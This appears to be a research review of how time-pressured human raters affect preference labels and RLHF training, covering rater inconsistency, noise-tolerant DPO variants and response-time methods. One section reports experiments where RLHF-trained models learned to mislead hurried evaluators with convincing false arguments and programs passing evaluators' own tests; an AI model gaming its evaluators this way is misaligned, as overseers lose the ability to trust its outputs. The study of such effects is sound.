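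In the interviews, raters repeatedly described having about five minutes for a task. A former rater for the contractor Outlier sometimes had about that long to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater at Telus, another contractor, had five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours, and was not paid for extra time. Two of the Telus workers earned $14 an hour, so spending ten minutes on a five-minute task would cut their pay to $7 an hour. Andrew Lauzon, who rates Google's AI models, recalled being told to ask Gemini, one of those models, about anything he didn't know instead of researching it himself, which means that labels produced this way partly reflect Gemini's answers.

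The union recruited through social media and worker networks, so it may have reached unhappy workers more easily than contented ones. Still, the complaints are not new. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report that Google's contract workers had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* adds that the guidelines sometimes let them rely on what they already knew or a quick web search. One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. But conditions vary widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, bankers and other specialists training AI models at rates reaching $150 an hour and more.

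A time limit is tighter when there is more to read. The table assumes that a rater reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult, and reads each answer once. It excludes the time she needs to read the user's question.

| Length of each answer | Time to read both | Left over from 3 minutes | Left over from 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 1 min 15 s | 1 min 45 s | 3 min 45 s |
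| 300 words | 2 min 30 s | 30 s | 2 min 30 s |
| 500 words | 4 min 10 s | None (1 min 10 s short) | 50 s |

Chatbots commonly give 300-word answers. With a three-minute limit, reading answers of that length would leave the rater with the tenancy question half a minute to find the legal mistake, look up the law and decide.

People who judge text for researchers have no such limit, and they take about as long as the table suggests. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, a minute more than reading alone would take. The fastest annotator's median was 108 seconds, which implies reading more than 550 words a minute. The researchers kept this annotator's ratings, partly because the pace stayed steady, though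 someone who skimmed every story could also keep a steady pace. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers from large American firms spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments of AI-written legal work, or nearly five minutes each. Limits of three to five minutes are therefore not absurd, but they leave little time to check anything in longer answers.

### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should check that people's ratings express preferences before averaging them. Survey researchers have worried about this problem for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters who must score every answer may likewise score some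 without having a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. They looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They examined 44 cases where the same person had rated the same answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
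| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
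| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political remark about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A constructed preference still carries some information. The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may care about both qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. They object to treating a non-attitude the same way, because it involves no preference to estimate.

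They propose four tests. A company can show a rater the same item twice, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, two scores count as consistent if they differ by no more than about 15 points. In their scheme, failing the repeat test suggests a non-attitude, and failing the rewording test suggests a constructed preference. Scores that change with the order of the answers suggest that the rater is saving effort. Conflicting scores on related items could mean that the rater has no position or hasn't settled on one.

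Consistency tests don't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. To find these differences, a company would have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

The tests also can't distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who is in a hurry. The hurried rater in the drift-diffusion example had a stable preference, yet she repeated her own answer only 61% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. More time would make her more consistent, but it wouldn't give raters a strong opinion about a reply to "Hello".

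### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is. For the same reason, the 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification is also partly circular. All the inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic content were classified as non-attitudes, but the definition of a non-attitude already refers to content that gives people nothing to prefer.

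To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of similar PRISM items that the same person had rated. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), but only 65 of those had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater may have noticed a real difference between two replies to the same prompt. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, though some of that inconsistency may also reflect real differences between replies.

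The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives cleaner evidence. People rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that contained the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

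In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse. People put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points 8% of the time. One person rated a prompt about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. The article's overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, combines all seven pairs and counts any gap of 15 points or more. This overstates the inconsistency, because a large gap may be right in these four pairs. The 17% and 8% figures are better measures.

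Three pairs of prompts is a small sample, and rewording can change what a prompt implies. In one pair, the user asks how to take apart an app's code. One version mentions that the user is studying penetration testing (attacking a system to find its security flaws), and the other asks how a security researcher would do it. A rater might reasonably trust one user more than the other, but probably not by 81 points, the gap between one person's scores for the two versions.

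Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much people's scores changed, but only inferred why. They cite earlier work to argue that time pressure encourages snap judgments, and don't compare hurried with unhurried ratings, so haste could have caused much of the inconsistency or none of it. People also contradicted themselves when choosing between kidney patients at their own pace.

They do reject a related explanation, inattention, because raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. But a rater can pass an easy check and still have too little time to judge a difficult pair.

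### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings are biased as well as noisy, because less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. That would make the inconsistency a more serious problem than noise alone. On average, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

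The article's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by removing inconsistent raters, but the main text describes them as the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would shift the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

Some verdicts would also have changed if the same number of raters had been removed at random. If five raters split three to two on a prompt and a company removes two of them at random, the majority changes 30% of the time. To measure how much inconsistency contributes to the 18.6%, one would have to subtract the changes caused by random removal.

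The link between consistency and strictness may partly come from the scale itself. A rater who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never be 15 points away from her own earlier score, even if she doesn't read the prompts, while a rater who uses the middle of the scale has room to move in both directions. Raters who scored everything near zero would look consistent too, but few people would score requests for help sabotaging a reactor that low. So the strict raters may not be the careful ones, and a company that kept only the strict raters could make its chatbot refuse more requests without improving its data.

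Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. They found that personal characteristics, including demographics and political views, explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company can't easily avoid the problem by hiring raters with different characteristics.

### Confident answers

The evidence is better for a consistent bias in how people judge the facts in an answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

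The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

In a related experiment with the same kind of workers, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people make the task easier by favoring qualities they can judge at a glance, such as fluency, over those they would have to look up. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

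The models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers who did the checking knew what they were looking for. But a more recent study also found that people miss errors that take thought to spot. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggested labels that included planted mistakes. When spotting a mistake required a real understanding of the labelling rules, they were right only 31% of the time.

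More time might not solve this. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression of an answer affects everything they think about it afterwards, though the study did not vary how long raters had. Extra time would probably help a rater who used it to look up the law, but perhaps not one who only reread a confident answer.

### Film choices against a fast clock

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) varied how long people had to make choices and then trained algorithms on the results, though people were choosing films, not chatbot answers. Participants picked four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name the researchers had picked at random to suggest a particular race and gender. Because the names were random, a tendency to choose films recommended by people of one's own group couldn't reflect the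 quality of the films. Some participants had five minutes, were told this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. If haste had only made people click more randomly, this preference would have shrunk.

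Agan and colleagues then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The own-group preference was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 among unhurried ones, and either could have been due to chance. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed more favouritism, 3.3 places compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away individual quirks and turns small differences in popularity into differences in rank, which can make a faint bias much more visible. That doesn't explain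 why hurried choices produced a more biased algorithm when they were no more biased themselves.

The estimates in that experiment were also uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, which is as large as the difference between the two conditions in the first experiment. It is therefore quite possible that haste made little difference to the choices in either experiment.

Agan and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory by examining two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from quick reactions to them, while People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions that users say they think about more. With 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. People You May Know showed no detectable racial bias among the 436 users tested.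 The pattern was the same in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims. These results are suggestive, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices they learn from.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the general difficulty as predicting one thing while hoping for another. For example, an algorithm might learn to predict a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses when its designers want the ones she would make on reflection. Preference labels create the same difficulty, and Agan and colleagues' first experiment is some evidence that quick judgments can differ from reflective ones in a consistent direction. However, the people choosing films in that experiment could pick whatever they liked, while raters are supposed to judge quality, so the size of the effect may not be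 the same for preference labels.

### Whether speed matters on easy comparisons

A company might reply that most comparisons are easy enough to judge quickly, and that averaging corrects errors in the rest. Several findings support this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study almost always spotted an answer to the wrong question. In the kidney experiments, people hardly ever contradicted themselves on pairs where almost everyone agreed.

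Averaging can also cope with a lot of random error. According to research that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 20% of labels are noisy in many preference datasets. If a fifth of labels were reversed at random, an answer that 90% of careful raters would choose over the other would still get 74% of the labels.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their speed had no meaningful relationship with how often they agreed. However, their agreement fell sharply during the project, and two of the three seemed to start labelling automatically, so habit may have reduced agreement more than speed did. But tweets are short, the study did not impose different speeds, and people can agree because the same feature has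 misled them all.

Other evidence suggests that annotators do better with more time. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who spent more time on the task were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels. They too set their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce annotators' performance.

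The reply works best when the better answer is easy to recognize. The tenancy pair looks easy, but a rater could quickly and confidently choose the wrong answer. Asking her how hard the choice was wouldn't reveal the mistake, and averaging ratings wouldn't remove it if most raters made it too. Comparisons like this are probably becoming more common as models improve. Even in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, language errors appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so raters had to choose on other grounds, some of which take longer to check.

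No published study appears to have given the same raters the same pairs of chatbot answers under both a short time limit and a long one. Such a study would need a comparison group that was never rushed, an analysis that included every rater, and pairs with known factual mistakes to show whether extra time makes judgments more accurate or just changes them.

This experiment would not be expensive. In the drift-diffusion example, 32% of answers changed with haste and 21% without it. If the real difference were that large and every judgment were independent, about 250 repeated pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Judging each pair twice would take 1,000 judgments, or 83 hours at five minutes each. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union's survey, that would cost about $1,250. A real study would need to be larger because one person's judgments tend to resemble each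 other, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* worked for nearly three times as many hours.

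## What happens when models are trained on hurried or timed judgments

Random mistakes in preference labels do little damage to a trained chatbot until they become very common. Consistent mistakes do more damage, because training rewards a model for whatever raters fail to catch. No published study appears to have trained the same chatbot on both hurried and unhurried labels. The evidence comes from researchers who deliberately added errors to labels, and from one disputed experiment in which people judged a model's answers under a time limit. Other researchers treat raters' speed as useful information, since people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference.

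### Labels reversed on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. They treated a larger model's labels as correct, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to standard RLHF that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before DPO.

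When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

These models are now old and very small, but one of the conditions matches the simplest account of haste. In that condition, the chance of an error depended on a temperature, and errors were more common on close calls than on clear ones. For the conversation data, a temperature of 0.53 gave 20% errors and 1.06 gave 30%. Halving a rater's thresholds in the drift-diffusion model doubles the temperature, so haste of this kind would have raised the error rate from 20% to 30% and lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Doubling the temperature again would give about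 38% errors, close to where the damage grows quickly. Gao and colleagues cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagreed with the correct answer. A company could probably tolerate some haste if its error rate were near the bottom of that range, but not if it were near the top.

Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not reduce the harm. Discarding pairs of answers that were close in quality helped when errors fell mostly on those pairs, even though it removed over half of the data, but it did not help when errors were equally likely on every pair. This filter also relied on the larger model's own scores, and a company would not need raters if it already had perfect scores.

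None of the errors in these experiments favoured a particular kind of answer, such as a longer one, so we can learn about noise from the results but not about bias.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

If every label has the same known chance of being wrong, a simple formula can cancel the errors on average. DPO works by reducing a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the chatbot comes to favour the labelled answer. Let L be the loss with the label as given and L′ the loss with the label reversed. If a share ε of labels is wrong, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction

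Corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and a pair has a loss of 1 under the correct label and 3 under the wrong one. The corrected loss is 0.33 when the label is correct and 3.67 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 3.67 = 1, the same as with perfect labels. But the individual values vary much more, so training needs more data. The calculation also uses a single error rate, while hurried raters make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others.

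Newer methods assess each label separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with the preference that the chatbot has learned so far. When the two conflict strongly, training partly reverses the label, and when the chatbot barely favours either answer, training treats the pair more like a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight, which stays at 1 if the label matches the chatbot's learned preference. At a weight of one half, training ignores the label, and below that it starts to push towards the other answer.

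Luo and colleagues tested several methods on 19,852 comparisons, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Formula with known error rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
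| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

These methods mostly do not find and repair the wrong labels, although the last two rows suggest that they do. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had reversed, so they could check the corrections. PLC-DPO did no better than correcting labels at random. When 10% of labels were reversed, 10% of its corrections fell on reversed labels, and when 30% were reversed, 30% did. The reliability weights did better, since 26% to 51% of the labels they flagged were reversed, but they flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Cho and colleagues report a more favourable result for their own method, which rated a reversed label as more suspicious than an unreversed one 73% of the time.

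Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less hard on pairs that are difficult for the chatbot, whether or not their labels are wrong. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO.

Having only one label per pair also limits what any method can learn. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows exactly how strongly people prefer one answer and must decide whether a label records a rater's choice or its reverse. If both are equally likely beforehand, this person will be wrong at least 1 / (1 + exp(d)) of the time, where d is the score gap between the answers. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. A surprising label may come from a rater who really chose the less popular answer, and a second rater's label would help determine whether it did.

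Bias is harder to correct because the chatbot learns it too, and the labels that conflict with what it learned will often be the careful ones. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the labeling errors depended on a feature unrelated to quality. The error in the direction of the learned preferences was 0.591 on their scale with ordinary training and 0.566 with reliability weights. Training on correct labels still left an error of 0.153, so the weights removed only about 6% of the avoidable error.

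### Judging a model in three minutes

Training can also make raters' mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

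Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a general reward model, built from the preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

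| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model was correct about as often after training as before. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. In the second row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing at random. They put in as much effort with the trained model as with the original, using the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

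Evaluators had far too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is probably around 3,700 words, or more than 15 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After training, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests.

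An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, with 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. In three minutes, an evaluator catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, so she accepts 4 + 7 = 11 of the 50 wrong answers, or 22%. Training rewards the model for answers she accepts, so replacing an obvious error with a subtle one raises its expected reward. If the model replaces 30 of them, she accepts 1 + 28 = 29 wrong answers, or 58%. The model's approval rate rises by 18 percentage points, even though it is no more accurate and she is just as careful as before.

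If a rater had half an hour and caught 90% of both obvious and subtle errors, training would not favor subtler errors. The time limit matters because it makes raters miss some kinds of errors much more often than others. A company that measures its raters' accuracy before training may therefore overestimate how accurate they will be afterwards.

Wen and colleagues did not test hurried labels directly, though. They limited the time of the people who judged the finished models, but the task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit. No evaluators judged the same answers without a limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise in mistakes was due to time pressure.

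### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the model received only the beginning of each passage, which they estimate left it without the information it needed in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received the question, both answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly more often, and could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

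They then repeated the training with the general reward model, complete passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of why accuracy didn't improve in the original experiment, but the older model or its training must have contributed to the decline.

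Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and nobody has checked whether a model that is right 72% of the time became better at defending its remaining mistakes. They also did not retrain the programming model. About 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, so the programming result is probably the more reliable of the two.

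According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The original article doesn't mention this choice. The comparison has some merit, because a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who has no time to read it. The reading task is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it illustrates what training can do when the rater can't check the facts and the model can't find them. The repeat experiment suggests that a model will often learn to answer correctly if that is a practical way to get approval.

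### What decision times add

The time a rater takes can supply some of the information about strength of preference that her label leaves out. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The drift-diffusion formulas then give

Mean signed choice = P − (1 − P) = tanh(av)

Mean signed choice / mean decision time = tanh(av) / ((a/v) × tanh(av)) = v/a

If the threshold a stays the same, this ratio is proportional to the strength of the preference, v.

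Suppose 100 raters with a = 1 compare two pairs of answers. On the first pair, 88 choose the better answer, and the average time is 0.76 units. The mean signed choice is (88 − 12)/100 = 0.76, so the ratio of mean choice to mean time is 0.76/0.76 = 1. On the second pair, 98 choose the better answer, and the average time is 0.48 units, so the ratio is 0.96/0.48 = 2, which means the preference is twice as strong as on the first pair.

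The votes differ here, so choices alone would have been enough. But if v is 3 for one pair and 6 for another, 100 raters would probably be unanimous on both. Their average times would still differ, at 0.33 and 0.17 units, and the ratio would show that the second preference is twice as strong as the first.

### Methods that learn from speed

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses this ratio in a system that chooses which questions to ask a person and has a fixed amount of that person's time to find the best option. The system assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. It calculates the ratio for each pair of options, then fits the weights by ordinary linear regression. Response times help most when preferences are strong, as with an online shopper who skips nearly every product, and add little but do no harm when preferences are weak.

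Most feedback on chatbots doesn't come from a system that picks its questions this way, and a reward model is more complicated than a weighted sum. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the approach to these conditions. They start with rough estimates of the preference, r₀, and of the average decision time, t. Then they choose the final estimate r to make the following quantity as small as possible on average, where Y is the signed choice and T is the time the person took:

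(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

The middle term reduces the effect of errors in the rough estimates. In the earlier example, the true preference was 1 and the average time was 0.76. If t is 10% too high, dividing the mean choice by t gives 0.91, which is 9% too low. If r₀ is also 10% too high, this formula gives 1.01. The remaining error is only about 1% because the formula multiplies the two errors together instead of passing them straight into the result.

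*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the drift-diffusion model. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups that should be similar, such as all those by one annotator, and trains the reward model to predict larger score gaps for the faster ones. The method uses only the order of the times within each group, so a slow annotator's times are never compared with a fast annotator's. In simulations, it matched standard training while using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the times showed that this advantage depended on the information in them.

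When raters differ, their pooled judgments can also favour a different answer from their average preference. Suppose that 70 raters mildly prefer answer A (v = 1) and 30 strongly prefer answer B (v = −5), all with the same threshold (a = 1). The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, which favours B, but A gets about 62% of the votes. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time also favours A, with a ratio of about 0.39. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice according to its own response time before averaging. They prove that this recovers the true average even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once, provided all raters share the same threshold.

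But if some raters are simply hastier than others, their votes will count for more than they should. Even when the assumption holds, not everyone will agree that 30 people with strong feelings should outweigh 70 with mild ones.

Sun and colleagues use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person. They prove that a simple type of transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots, can't always learn that person's preferences from choices alone, however many it receives. Adding response times removes this limitation in the setting they analyze.

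| Work | Data used for testing | Response times |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulations based on three real datasets | Simulated |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Artificial data and preferences between images | Simulated |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Artificial data, language modelling and control tasks | Simulated for the artificial data; other signals of strength elsewhere |
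| Echenique and colleagues | Artificial data and choices between sooner and later rewards | Simulated and real |
| Sun and colleagues | Artificial data and human decision-making datasets | Simulated and real |

None of these tests used recorded times from people comparing chatbot answers. In its language test, *ResponseRank* used agreement between annotators instead of speed. Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard datasets for training chatbots don't include response times, although they would be easy to record. Simulations that generate times from a drift-diffusion model can't show whether real raters behave as the model predicts.

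### When a fast answer is not a strong preference

All of these methods need raters to stop when they have enough evidence, but a strict deadline makes them stop at a set time instead. Suppose an employer cuts off every comparison after 0.25 units of time, and the rater picks whichever answer the evidence favours at that moment. She is right 93% of the time when v = 3 and 99.9% of the time when v = 6. Since her time is always 0.25, the ratios are about 3.5 and 4.0, so a preference that is twice as strong appears only 15% stronger.

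A looser deadline may just lead her to lower her thresholds. In the earlier example, halving a from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the score gap estimated from choices from 2 to 1, but it raises v/a from 1 to 2. Haste therefore lowers the estimate of her preference from a method that uses only choices and raises the estimate from one that uses speed. A company with enough answers to the same pair could remove the threshold's effect by multiplying the two figures, since 2av × v/a = 2v². This works only if haste has changed nothing besides the threshold.

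Long texts cause a different problem, because much of the recorded time goes on reading. If a rater spends 75 seconds reading two short answers and 250 seconds reading two long ones, then takes 10 seconds to decide each time, using the total time makes her preference between the long answers look about a third as strong as her preference between the short ones. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time not spent deciding as constant when people compare images, but that it may vary with the text in language tasks. Grouping comparisons by length, as *ResponseRank* allows, should help unless a rater skims some long answers and reads others carefully.

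Inattention affects the methods differently. If a rater clicks randomly and instantly on 40% of pairs, her mean signed choice and her mean time both fall by 40%, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But a method that ranks her individual answers by speed will treat the random clicks as her strongest preferences. Echenique and colleagues' method is also vulnerable. It estimates the raters' shared threshold mainly from the fastest answers, so a few instant clicks could make that threshold look much lower than it is.

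Many paid raters also work under an employer's time limit or lose money if they exceed it, so they can't freely decide when to stop. A company would have to remove those pressures before it could learn from the raters' speed, and the resulting improvement in the labels might be more useful than the timing data.

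## Accepting or overriding AI advice against the clock

Haste can make people worse at supervising AI systems in two opposite ways. In some experiments, hurried people accept more of the system's wrong advice. In others, they stick to their own answer and ignore advice that might have corrected it. Which happens seems to depend largely on whether they see the advice before forming their own view.

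### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose software advises an emergency doctor on whether to admit each of 100 patients with chest pain, and its advice is right for 80. She can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures over-reliance only on cases where the AI is wrong and under-reliance only on cases where it is right. The invented figures below show why it helps to measure the two separately.

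| | Unhurried | Hurried, leans on the advice | Hurried, ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 | 56 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 | 70 |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Share of right advice rejected | 10% | 2.5% | 30% |

In the second column, the doctor is just as accurate when hurried, but she catches only 4 of the software's 20 mistakes instead of 10. A hospital that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the drop until the software got worse. If the software were right only 60% of the time, the unhurried doctor would make 74 correct decisions and the hurried one about 67.

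Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. Accepting wrong advice doesn't prove that someone has this bias, because they might have made the same mistake without the advice. Some researchers therefore record people's judgments before showing them the advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a quiz experiment that didn't vary the time limit, teams switched to the AI's wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where their initial answer was right. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer from the AI.

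### Advice on the screen from the start

When advice arrives together with the question, accepting it is much faster than checking it, so we would expect people to accept more of it under a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

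In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could keep working after it reached zero and turned red. Some saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. The scores below give half credit for a second-best medicine, and "poor advice" includes second-best recommendations.

| | Score, no countdown | Score, countdown | Seconds per puzzle, no countdown | Seconds per puzzle, countdown | Poor advice accepted, no countdown | Poor advice accepted, countdown |
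|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

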